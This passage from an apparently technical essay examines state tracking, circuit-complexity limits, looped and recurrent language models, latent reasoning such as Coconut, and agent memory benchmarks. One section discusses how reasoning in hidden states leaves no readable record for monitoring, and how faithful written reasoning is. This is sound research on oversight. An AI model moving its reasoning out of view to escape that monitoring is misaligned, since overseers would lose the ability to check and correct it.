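Putting the problem in TC⁰ would require a method whose number of rounds never grows. With two cups this is easy, because an odd number of swaps reverses them and an even number leaves them as they were. With more cups, the order of the swaps also matters. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 turns ABCDE into BCADE, but the same swaps in the opposite order give CABDE. For three or four cups, the problem breaks down into a fixed number of counting steps, so it lies in TC⁰. For five, the rearrangements form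 a nonsolvable group, so this breakdown is impossible. David Barrington proved in 1989 that the problem is then complete for NC¹, which means that simple constant-depth circuits can translate any problem in NC¹ into it. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) restates both results.

If circuits of fixed depth could track five cups through any number of swaps, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. The claim that a transformer can't do this in one pass therefore assumes that the two classes are different. But as Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) point out in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, nobody has unconditionally proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰.

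Even if the classes differ, the theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular model must fail. If each round of pairing took four layers, for instance, an 80-layer model could do 20 rounds, enough for a million swaps. So the theorem alone cannot explain why a large model fails on a few hundred.

The same structure appears in more useful tasks. Merrill and colleagues find it in programs that exchange the values of variables, stories in which people trade coins, and chess games recorded as pairs of squares. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that tracking five or more objects in a video is at least as hard. But the wording of a task can change its difficulty. Standard chess notation, which names the piece that moves, may be easier to follow than pairs of squares.

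### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought removes the fixed limit on steps. After each swap, the model can write out the new order. This text serves as a recurrent state, since the next pass needs only that order and the next swap.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this helps as the number of written tokens grows. The table combines its results with a tighter bound for the logarithmic case from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey. The last column ignores constant factors.

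| Written tokens, for an input of length n | What the model can solve | Tokens at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | 0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ | 10 |
| Proportional to n | Any task with a fixed number of possible states, including the cups | 1,000 |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | 1,000,000, if n² |

A chain of thought whose length is logarithmic in the input length n adds little power because there are few possible chains. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^(c log n) chains of length c log n, which is polynomial in n for constant V and c. A polynomial-size circuit can check all of them in parallel and pick the one the model would have written. This argument concerns how the circuit's size grows with n. For a real vocabulary the circuit would be extremely large, so ten written tokens may still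 help a real model.

The results for longer chains assume idealised attention and a slightly altered normalisation step. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also finds that a linear number of steps is enough for five cups, using constant precision and token vectors whose length grows with log n. Two different sets of assumptions lead to the same conclusion, so it probably doesn't depend on a detail of the model.

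Chain of thought has a bottleneck that neuralese is meant to remove. At each step, only the written token, which carries at most 16.6 bits, passes from the top of the network back to the bottom. The order of five cups fits in one token because it needs only seven bits. An arbitrary arrangement of chess pieces needs about 237 bits, so it takes 15 tokens. A model can avoid rewriting the whole board by writing only what changed and using attention to find the latest entry for each square. The proofs for long chains of thought use the same method to simulate a computer's memory. The bottleneck therefore matters most when an intermediate result is hard to put into words, such as a set of weak preferences among thousands of possible plans.

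### Recurrence inside the network

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times and feeds all of its internal numbers back in each time, so no information has to pass through a token. Each loop updates every position at once, so a number of loops proportional to log n is enough to combine the swaps in pairs. The same number of written tokens is not enough if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looping can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations. But the number of loops has to grow with the input, because a model that always loops eight times still has a fixed depth.

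Classical recurrent networks, which came before transformers, read one token at a time and update a list of numbers:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the new token and f includes a nonlinear operation, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The list h can store the order of the cups, so one layer can follow any number of swaps. But as with neuralese, training is slow because the network must finish one token before it starts the next. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that better engineering probably can't remove this delay. Nonlinear recurrent networks can solve problems that are thought to need circuits whose depth grows with (log n)², where n is the context length. For contexts of 64,000 to a million tokens, that means 16 to 20 times as many sequential stages as a depth of log n.

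State-space models such as S4 and Mamba seemed to avoid the trade-off. They also carry a state forward, but they update it linearly:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

where Aₜ and Bₜ are matrices. A computer can combine a long series of linear updates in pairs, just as it can combine swaps, which makes training fast. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 and Mamba nevertheless can't go beyond TC⁰. In S4, the matrix A is the same at every step. In Mamba it depends on the token, but it is diagonal, so it can only multiply each number in the state by some factor. The order of such multiplications makes no difference, and none of them can move a number from one place to another.

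Their experiments supported this. They trained networks on long sequences of rearrangements of five objects and recorded how many layers each design needed to reach 90% accuracy. A classical recurrent network needed only one layer at every length, while transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. A version of S4 with a full matrix that depended on the token also needed only one layer, and it could still combine its updates in pairs.

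A full matrix for every token is expensive, so later designs use a cheaper one. In DeltaNet it is

Aₜ = I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ

where I is the matrix that changes nothing, kₜ is a vector of length 1 and βₜ is a number, both computed from the token. Suppose βₜ = 2 and kₜ has 1/√2 in position 1, −1/√2 in position 3 and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by Aₜ then exchanges the first and third numbers in the state, which is exactly a swap of two cups. If the designers keep βₜ between 0 and 1, the matrix can shrink or erase part of the state but can't make this exchange. RWKV-7, another recent design, also escapes the TC⁰ limit.

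These linear designs still fall short of classical recurrence. When Merrill, Jiang and colleagues trained several kinds of network to decide whether two points in a graph are connected, only the nonlinear recurrent ones did well.

### Recursive calls

A long chain of thought eventually fills the context window. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) avoid this by letting a model call itself. The model writes a subproblem between special markers, and the surrounding software pauses the current context and opens a new one containing only the subproblem. When the model finishes, the software passes the answer back to the original context and discards the reasoning behind it. A subproblem can lead to further calls, which may leave many contexts paused at once.

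Local space, S(n), is the length of the longest single context. Paused contexts don't count, because the software can store them elsewhere. The main theorem of Yang and colleagues is that for any S(n) ≥ n, recursive models with local space O(S(n)) can solve every problem that a conventional computer can solve in time exp(O(S(n))). O(·) means "at most proportional to".

The model can work out what a computer's memory contains at one place after step t from what a few relevant places contained after step t − 1, and work those out the same way, back to the start. It therefore never needs to hold the whole computation at once. To specify each subproblem, the model needs only the input, a step number and a position. For a computation of T steps, the step number and position each take about log T digits, or about 40 binary digits for a trillion steps.

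Without recursion, a chain of thought in a context of length S(n) can solve only problems that take time roughly proportional to S(n)² or less. A model that periodically summarises its context and deletes the original text can solve more, including any problem that needs no more than about S(n) units of memory. Yang and colleagues prove that no method that keeps a single context can do better. Deep recursion can solve problems beyond this limit, but giving the software more elaborate rules for managing the recursive calls adds no further power under the same limit on local space.

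In the theorem, recursion reduces the context a model needs but not the computation time. An exponentially long computation remains exponentially long, and a model that doesn't store earlier answers may recompute them repeatedly. The number of paused contexts can also grow exponentially. Recursion also can't shorten the input that a call has to read.

Yang and colleagues trained the same small transformer on a solver's search records for Go positions on a 4×4 board, using three formats. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive version reproduced 38.5% of the records exactly, compared with 1.0% for ordinary chain of thought and 5.6% for a method that erased and summarised its work. But the solver had already divided each problem into subproblems, so the result doesn't show that a model could discover a good division on its own.

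### What training finds

A proof that an architecture can solve a problem shows that suitable weights exist. Theorists usually construct those weights by hand, and training may never find them. In the 2024 experiments by Merrill and colleagues, transformers also needed more layers for longer sequences from a solvable group, although that problem is in TC⁰. Either transformers can't express everything in TC⁰, or training failed to find the solution.

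*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) more directly compares what networks can express with what they learn in training. Its networks, each with 275 million weights, were trained on sequences of 8 to 256 updates to a set of variables, then tested on up to 64,000. When the updates included swaps, the transformers didn't fully learn the task even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a later version of DeltaNet, can express the solution at any length if β can reach 2. It learned the training lengths perfectly but stayed accurate only up to about ten times those lengths.

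Proofs can also understate what a network can compute. With β limited to 1, Gated DeltaNet still handled updates such as x = x + 5, where x wraps around after reaching a maximum. An earlier proof appeared to rule out tasks of this kind, but it assumed exact arithmetic, and a network can use rounding to produce the necessary cycle.

Swaps are hard to learn partly because changing a single update can change the final answer. A network that follows most of the updates correctly may therefore do no better than guessing, so training provides little feedback on partial progress. Starting with examples whose answers were less sensitive to single updates hardly helped.

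The benchmark also included four frontier models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All did well when each update set a variable to a given value. With swaps or updates such as x = x + 5, they fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Small uncorrected errors could explain this, since they accumulate over thousands of updates in the way LeCun describes. The TC⁰ bound can't explain it for a model that reasons in writing, because a chain of thought of linear length is enough in principle to track the updates.

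Under the working test, this limitation is an engineering gap. Writing out intermediate steps and using better recurrent designs already close part of it, and a model that can run code could track the cups with a short program.

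## How much has built-in recurrence improved trained models?

Several groups have trained on ordinary text transformers that run the same layers repeatedly in a loop. In most of their experiments, looping improved a model of a given size. But using the same computing power for additional layers usually gave slightly better results.

### Inside a looped model

Huginn is a looped language model with 3.5 billion weights. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained it on about 800 billion tokens. It has two input layers, a shared block of four layers that runs r times, and two output layers:

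e = P(x)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, r

p = C(sᵣ)

The input layers P turn the text x into lists of numbers, e. Starting from a random state s₀, the shared block R combines e with the current state on each loop to produce a new state. Supplying e on every loop keeps the computation tied to the text and helps it settle on the same result from any starting state. The output layers C turn the final state into a probability for every possible next token. With r = 32 loops, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight.

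During training, the software draws r, the number of loops, at random, with an average of about 32. Most draws fall below the average and a few are much larger, so the model learns to give usable output at many values of r. After training, the operator can fix r, or the software can stop when another loop barely changes the predicted probabilities. With this stopping rule, the model used an average of 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics, so the number of loops doesn't depend only on how much calculation a question needs.

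Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, built a learned stopping rule into their Ouro models, which run their whole stack of layers up to four times. After loop t, a small gate outputs a probability λₜ of stopping there. The probability of having stopped by loop n is

1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ)

and the software stops once this reaches a chosen threshold. If λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.5, the total after two loops is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so a threshold of 0.5 ends the computation there.

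Training on prediction loss alone tends to make the gate always use the last loop, because loops that are given more probability receive more training and improve further. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a term that encourages spreading the probability over several depths. They then trained the gate separately to continue only if another loop lowered the loss by more than about 0.005. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the smaller Ouro model scored about 66% with an average of 2.5 loops and 67% with all four.

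### Equal size or equal computing power

Geiping and colleagues also trained a version of Huginn with the same number of weights but whose shared block ran only once. After training both on 180 billion tokens, Huginn solved 10.2% of the school-level word problems in a test called GSM8K, and the other version solved 2.2%. But training Huginn took almost as much computation per token as training an ordinary model with 32 billion weights, about nine times as many as Huginn has. The extra loops clearly helped, but using the same computation for extra layers might have helped more.

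Ouro comes in two sizes, with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion weights. The table compares them with ordinary models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, using the scores that Zhu and colleagues report for base models.

| | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text, trillions of tokens | 7.7 | 36 | 7.7 | 36 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.4% | 73.2% | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 78.9% | 72.9% | 81.6% | 83.1% |
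| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 82.4% | 59.6% | 90.9% | 62.3% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4% | 77.4% | 78.7% | 84.8% |

Ouro's lead in competition mathematics is large, but looping may not be the main reason for it. Ouro was trained on different text from the models it was compared with, and the last stage of its pretraining included many questions with worked solutions. It also does more computation per token than the larger models in the comparison, since using 1.4 billion weights four times takes about as much computation as using 5.6 billion once. After further training on written solutions, Ouro 2.6B scored 50.3% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 66.7% for Qwen3 8B.

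An appendix to the same paper has a better-controlled comparison. Zhu and colleagues trained looped and ordinary models on the same 20 billion tokens. The ordinary models had a separate set of layers for each pass that the looped models made through their shared layers, so they had more layers to store, eight times as many with eight passes. The ordinary models did better at every size and depth. With four passes, their average lead over six tests was 3.9 percentage points at the smallest size listed and 2.5 at the largest.

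Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the trade-off more precisely. They trained 116 models in which text passed through 20 layers in total, with a shared block that ran one, two, four or eight times. More loops meant fewer distinct layers, so models of the same width did about the same work per token. In the Chinchilla scaling law, they replaced the number of weights N with

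N_once + r^φ × N_rec

where N_once counts the weights outside the shared block and N_rec counts those inside it. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be worth as much as having four separate blocks. If φ were 0, the repeats would be worth nothing. The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53, so four passes through one block were worth 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 blocks. A looped model with 410 million weights performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

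The disadvantage persisted in a run that used 20 times as much training computation as the largest models in the fit. The four-loop model's loss was 0.061 higher than the ordinary model's, so it typically gave the right token a probability about 6% lower. Even this run used only about one fifty-thousandth of GPT-4's training computation, so the result may not hold for frontier models. The value of φ also depends on the design, and it rose to 0.65 when Schwethelm and colleagues let two parallel streams of information pass between loops.

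Looping looks better when the number of weights is fixed. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 140 million and 370 million weights on fixed computing budgets, dividing each budget between loops and text in different ways. Test scores were mixed on small budgets, but looped models scored higher on the largest ones. On the largest budget, a 140-million-weight model with ten loops scored 16.2 on Core, a collection of language tests, against 15.0 without looping. With ten times the budget, the best split used about 2.5 times as many loops and six times as much text.

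Prairie and colleagues also trained a looped model with 770 million weights that scored 25.1 on Core, almost matching the 25.5 of an ordinary model with 1.3 billion. The looped model ran the middle third of its layers eight times, so by a rough count it did twice as much work per token as the ordinary one. That could be worthwhile on a phone with little memory, but a developer with enough memory would do better to add weights.

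### Hidden states in place of words

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", adds recurrence between reasoning steps. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) fed the network's last hidden state, the list of numbers its final layer produces, back in as the next input in place of a written token. Training started with written solutions and gradually replaced their steps with hidden states. *AI 2027* mentions this method as Meta's implementation of neuralese.

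The main experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On ProsQA, a logic test in which the model must find a path through a network of invented categories, Coconut answered 97.0% of the questions correctly, while written reasoning got 77.5%. Coconut also used fewer steps and tokens per problem, about 14 instead of 49. But on GSM8K it scored 34.1%, below the 42.9% for written reasoning.

Hao and colleagues suggest that the model succeeded on logic problems because one hidden state can represent several possible next steps at once, which lets the model explore them together before committing to one. Written reasoning did better on GSM8K, perhaps because its word problems offer fewer branches to explore and a written number preserves an intermediate result exactly.

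A later method, CODI, trains a model's hidden states to resemble those of a model that reasons in writing. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes experiments with CODI and Coconut on models of up to four billion weights. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that these hidden steps still take up places in the context window, while looping the layers does not.

### The small puzzle solvers

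Some of the most striking claims for recurrence come from tiny networks that solve only puzzles. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) presented a network with 27 million weights that learned to solve Sudoku, mazes and abstract grid puzzles from about 1,000 examples. It has a low-level and a high-level module, each with its own state. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) explains that the low-level module runs for several steps in each cycle, while the high-level module updates more slowly. The network scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of such grid puzzles, ahead of many commercial language models at the time.

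ARC Prize, which runs the test, examined the network in August 2025 and found that it scored 32% on puzzles kept from the public. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size made little difference. An outer loop, in which the network repeatedly revised its whole answer, mattered much more, especially during training. The network had also trained on the worked examples that accompany each test puzzle. When ARC Prize trained it on those examples alone, it still scored 31% on the public test, compared with 41% after the full training. Most of its skill was therefore specific to the puzzles it would be tested on.

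Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, kept the repeated revision and simplified the rest. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model has seven million weights in a single two-layer network, f, which updates both states:

z_L ← f(z_L, z_H + x)

z_H ← f(z_H, z_L)

Here x is the encoded puzzle. The network updates z_L several times for every update of z_H. The network scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Large language models have since scored higher on both.

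More loops do not always bring these networks closer to the answer. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model tends to stay in the first state it reaches that further loops leave unchanged. A puzzle can have several such states, and some of them are wrong. The puzzle solvers are good evidence that recurrence helps a small network learn a narrow procedure from few examples, but much weaker evidence on whether it would help a language model do unfamiliar work.

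### Costs of training and use

Looped transformers mostly avoid the training delay that affects neuralese, classical recurrence and Coconut, although the loops must still run in order.

Training a looped model also takes more memory and computation because the algorithm works backwards from the error, through every loop, to find how each weight contributed to it. The computer must therefore store or recalculate the intermediate results. Geiping and colleagues saved memory by going back through only the last eight loops. Schwethelm and colleagues tested going back through only the last half of the loops. This saved about 30% of the training computation per token, which let them train on more text, and the loss fell. But φ dropped from 0.45 to 0.38, probably because the early loops no longer received an accurate training signal.

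Small distortions can also grow from loop to loop. If each pass made the state 10% larger, 32 passes would make it 21 times as large. Two early attempts to train Huginn failed, though for other reasons. In one, the internal states for all tokens became nearly identical. In the other, the model learned to ignore the state passed between loops, so 32 loops gave the same predictions as one. Zhu and colleagues began Ouro with eight loops and cut them to four after the loss became unstable. Prairie and colleagues partly remedied the instability by limiting how much of the old state carries over directly into the next. Their model trained successfully at learning rates that made earlier designs fail.

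Each loop adds delay when running a trained model, and a standard implementation stores separate attention data for each loop (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). Ouro could discard most of this data while generating its answer, and its score barely fell on GSM8K and fell two points on MATH500.

Combining looping with reinforcement learning has also proved difficult. The fast software used to generate attempts requires every token to pass through the same number of layers, but in Ouro that number varies. Zhu and colleagues then fixed the number of loops at four, but reinforcement learning still brought no significant improvement. They suspect that such small models had little left to gain after extensive training on worked solutions. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in language models, so a frontier developer would need to make it work with looping before adopting the design.

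None of these experiments involved a frontier model. Huginn and Ouro, the largest looped language models that Schwethelm and colleagues cite, have about three billion weights. Leading companies publish few details of their architectures, so they could be using recurrence without announcing it.

### Can people still read the reasoning?

When a model reasons in hidden states, it leaves no text for people to check. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) says that this removes the model's "most accessible audit trail". In a July 2025 position paper, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations warned that people might be unable to monitor such models by reading their reasoning, and urged developers to consider this when choosing an architecture.

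Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer. Zhu and colleagues asked an ordinary reasoning model whether two questions meant the same thing. A simple classifier could predict the final answer almost perfectly from the model's activations before the model had written any reasoning, so the text apparently contributed little to the answer.

They argue that Ouro's reasoning is more faithful because its output layers can turn the state after each loop into a provisional answer, and these answers change. On 1,000 such pairs, the answer after loop two matched the answer after loop four only 36% of the time. This shows that the later loops affect the result. But for a question with two possible answers, agreement below 50% could also mean that the model's default answer had switched. The provisional answers also don't explain why the answer changed. *Dissecting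 Hierarchical Reasoning Models* similarly notes that reading information out of a network's state reveals what the state represents, but not how the network uses it.

### New abilities or fewer weights?

Looping does not seem to let a model store more facts. When Zhu and colleagues trained small networks to memorise invented biographies, both looped and ordinary networks stored about two bits per weight.

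Looping helped networks combine what they had learned. In one test, networks had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, such as (a × b) + (c − d), without writing intermediate steps, and give the remainder after division by 23. On expressions with 24 operations, an ordinary 12-layer network got 34.8% right. A three-layer network that looped four times did the same amount of computation and got 92.2% right. These were the best of three runs for each design, and better training might have narrowed the gap. One likely reason for the gain is that a looped network can learn a repeated step once and reuse it, while an ordinary network must learn it separately in different layers.

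Ouro's results on MMLU show a similar pattern. Going from one loop to four raised the model's score from 31% to 79% in elementary mathematics, but only from 36% to 39% on questions about global facts. This comparison holds the weights fixed while computation grows, so it doesn't show that looping is better than adding layers. In Schwethelm and colleagues' tests at equal computing power, neither design was consistently better at mathematical word problems or basic reasoning tasks. They suggest that training on text with more reasoning might reveal a difference.

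In theory, recurrence helps when a model runs more loops for harder problems, but trained models have so far done this only within narrow limits. Ouro 2.6B, trained with four loops and then on worked solutions, scored 76% on a set of olympiad problems with four loops but 39% with eight. Prairie and colleagues built models that did not deteriorate in this way, but the models' gains levelled off near the average number of loops used in training.

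Recurrence has mainly let language models use fewer weights and, in Coconut's case, fewer tokens. The arithmetic test suggests that it can also make some multistep procedures much easier to learn, but a model that writes out its steps can often carry out such procedures already. The results give the engineering view limited support, since recurrence works and better designs have made each loop more useful. They don't yet show that adding recurrence to a frontier model would let it do something it couldn't do with written reasoning.

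## Can long contexts and written notes serve as long-term memory?

Looping a network's layers gives it more computation per token but doesn't help it remember work from earlier sessions. The simplest solution would be to keep all of that work in the context window. New employees often need six months or more before they are worth what they cost. If a record of those months fit in the window, a model could learn a job in context, without any change to its weights.

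The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sets out this argument in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), then disputes it. He objects that the store of activations would keep growing as the model learned from more users. People compress what they learn, and he thinks this compression helps them generalise. He also cites Dario Amodei's remark that models may get worse when they serve longer contexts than they were trained on. Patel thinks this suggests that skills learned on short tasks may not carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

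### The memory needed for six months

The activations Patel means are called keys and values. In each layer, the model computes a key and a value for every token. The key is used to determine how relevant the token is to later tokens, and the value holds the information that can be passed to them. The software stores both so that it doesn't have to recalculate them each time it processes a new token.

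Meta has published the design of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights. It has 126 layers, each with eight sets of keys and values. Each key or value contains 128 numbers, usually of two bytes each, so one token takes up

2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes

or about half a megabyte. A million tokens need 516 gigabytes, which would fill more than six of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips.

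Six months of work is about 1,000 hours. Someone who read or wrote 250 words a minute throughout would process roughly 20,000 tokens an hour, or 20 million in total. Storing the keys and values for those tokens would take 10.3 terabytes, about 13 times as much as the model's weights. Few people read or write without pause, so this overestimates the text, but it also leaves out everything they see. If the model took a screenshot every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens each, that would add 360 million tokens and 186 terabytes.

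Computation also grows with the number of stored tokens. In this design, each time the model processes a new token, attention takes about 8.3 million arithmetic operations per stored token. With 20 million stored tokens, that is 165 trillion operations, about 200 times as many as the rest of the network performs. Each job would also need its own store, whereas all users can share the same weights.

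Engineers can reduce these costs in several ways:

| What the system keeps from 20 million tokens | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Keys and values, Llama 3.1 405B | 10.3 terabytes |
| Compressed keys and values, DeepSeek-V3 | 1.4 terabytes |
| Keys and values of a summary one-hundredth as long, Llama 3.1 405B | 0.1 terabytes |
| The original text | 80 megabytes |

DeepSeek-V3, an open model from China, stores only 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers and reconstructs the keys and values from them. Sparse attention mainly saves computation. In DeepSeek-V3.2, each new token attends to at most 2,048 earlier ones, about one in 10,000 of the six-month total. The model still has to score every stored token to choose them, though scoring takes less computation than attention. It also has to keep the data for every token, because any token might be needed later.

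Patel's objection about scale is therefore partly about cost, which better designs can lower. His objection about compression is harder to answer by adding storage. An employee who has seen 500 refund requests usually remembers a rule and a few exceptions, while a model with all 500 in its context has to work out the rule again each time. The model could instead write the rule down once and keep only that, but this depends on how well models write and use such notes.

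### Retrieval, summaries, notes and dreaming

Retrieval systems keep text outside the context window and bring back the parts that seem relevant. In the basic version, software splits documents or past conversations into passages when they arrive, and a small network turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts each question in the same way and puts the passages with the most similar numbers into the context. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested a more selective system called Mem0, which extracts individual memories after each step and retrieves the ten most relevant before the next. But relevance can be hard to judge from similarity. For example, the question "Which restaurant should I book for Anna?" has little in common with a note that Anna carries an adrenaline pen, even though the note suggests she may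 have a serious food allergy.

When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the model writes a summary and the software replaces the original with it. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex do this automatically. The model reads the whole summary at every later step, so it doesn't have to search for anything. But it can't recover a detail that the summary left out unless the software saved the original elsewhere.

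Agents can also keep notes in files. They decide what to write as they work, and later open or search the files like any others. Reece (2026) points out that the agents Codex and OpenClaw keep their memory in many plain text files, so users can easily see what is there. Other systems update their notes at fixed times. Among those Asawa and colleagues tested, ACE updates a "playbook" of lessons after each completed problem, and another has the model revise a notepad every turn and adds the notes to the context for the next turn.

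ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, saved facts during a conversation, mostly when the user gave a clear cue such as "remember this". A year later, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that writes an account of the user from past conversations. In the version released in June 2026, this account is a prose profile divided into categories such as work and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. ChatGPT then uses the relevant parts in later conversations. The process also updates the account as time passes. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the month is over, so that ChatGPT stops recommending restaurants there.

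Glasp's *Your AI Is Dreaming About You* reports that the success rate on OpenAI's internal test of factual recall rose from 41.5% with ChatGPT's 2024 memory, which stored saved facts, to 82.8% with the new version. That is a large improvement in the kind of everyday recall on which GPT-5 scored zero under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. However, OpenAI designed and ran the test, and its evaluations measure whether ChatGPT remembers facts, follows preferences and keeps track of time, not whether it gets better at a job.

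### Do agents improve with experience?

Continual Learning Bench directly tests whether an agent improves as it works through a series of related problems. Each series comes from one of six fields: software engineering, database queries, disease forecasting, radio monitoring, sales forecasting and poker. It has a hidden structure that the agent can discover only through experience. In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon reviews and can make up to 15 exploratory queries for each. Some tables record prices in dollars and others in cents, and many names are obscure. An agent that remembers these quirks needs fewer queries later and earns a higher score. Halfway through, the tables are renamed and some columns reformatted, so some of what the agent learned is no longer true.

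A strong model might score well without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system twice, once with its accumulated memory and once starting afresh on every problem, and calculated

gain = (r_memory − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh)

where each r is an average score and r_max is the highest possible. If an agent scores 0.40 when starting afresh and 0.55 with memory, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 25%. The table groups some of the results by model. Each is an average over five runs of every task, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

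| Model | Memory | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full context | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, with summaries | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full context | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex, with summaries | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
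| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full context | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.20 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full context works better than dedicated memory systems. The results for Sonnet fit that conclusion, but Mem0 matched full context with GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better with Gemini. The ranges also overlap in several comparisons. Each series has only tens of problems, which favours full context. Over six months of work, the full context would no longer fit in the context window, and the agent would need some other kind of memory.

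Every system in the table improved with experience, but the best captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement. For most of these tasks, nobody knows how much a perfect learner could capture, so 100% may be out of reach. With full context, Sonnet learned clearly in sales forecasting and in radio monitoring, where it had to remember channels that had fallen silent, but it learned very little in poker, software engineering or disease forecasting. Agents often stuck to mistaken early conclusions even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. A more capable model did not necessarily learn more. With full context, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, less than the smaller Sonnet.

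The choice of tasks can also hide differences between memory systems. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested memory designs on series of coding, research and language tasks. In some series, later problems reused solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. In others, nothing guaranteed that earlier work would help. The differences between designs that learned well and those that learned badly were much clearer in the first kind of series. In the second kind, and on separate test problems, memory often helped little and sometimes made performance worse. So a memory that helps with a repetitive job might be useless or harmful in a more varied one.

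*SCLATE* (2026) compared ten combinations of harness and memory on ten models. Adding a separate memory system did not reliably beat the memory already built into the harness, and models differed widely in how well they used the same setup.

### When facts change

Outdated memories can be worse than no memory. *When Memory Lies* (2026) tested agents on a navigation task with deadly cells, where the map in their memory was outdated. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, relied on the old map, it reached its goal in 14.4% of attempts and died in 74.4%. With no memory, it reached its goal in 28.8% and died in 28.0%. Having no memory was also competitive or safer for the Claude and Qwen models tested. Removing outdated entries before the agent read them raised success by 18 to 24 percentage points in the harder settings, so most of the harm was avoidable.

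*TEPA* (2026) proposes revoking old records when newer evidence conflicts with them. It compares this with append-only memory, which adds new records without deleting old ones, and with no memory. Most of its benchmarks use fixed programs to carry out the tasks. This isolates the effect of the memory rule, but it doesn't show how well a strong language model could tell old records from new ones.

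A model may not be able to tell which of its stored records are current. *StaleBench* (2026) compared two memory systems that ranked the same record first for every question. When the records were shown without dates, the accuracy of the model reading them still differed by 29.5 points in one comparison and 65.6 in another. The other retrieved records must have made the difference, since a correct first result can come with older records that contradict it. Deleting replaced records fixes this, but only if the software detects that two records concern the same fact, which can be hard when they share almost no words, as with "lives in Leeds" and "has just moved to York".

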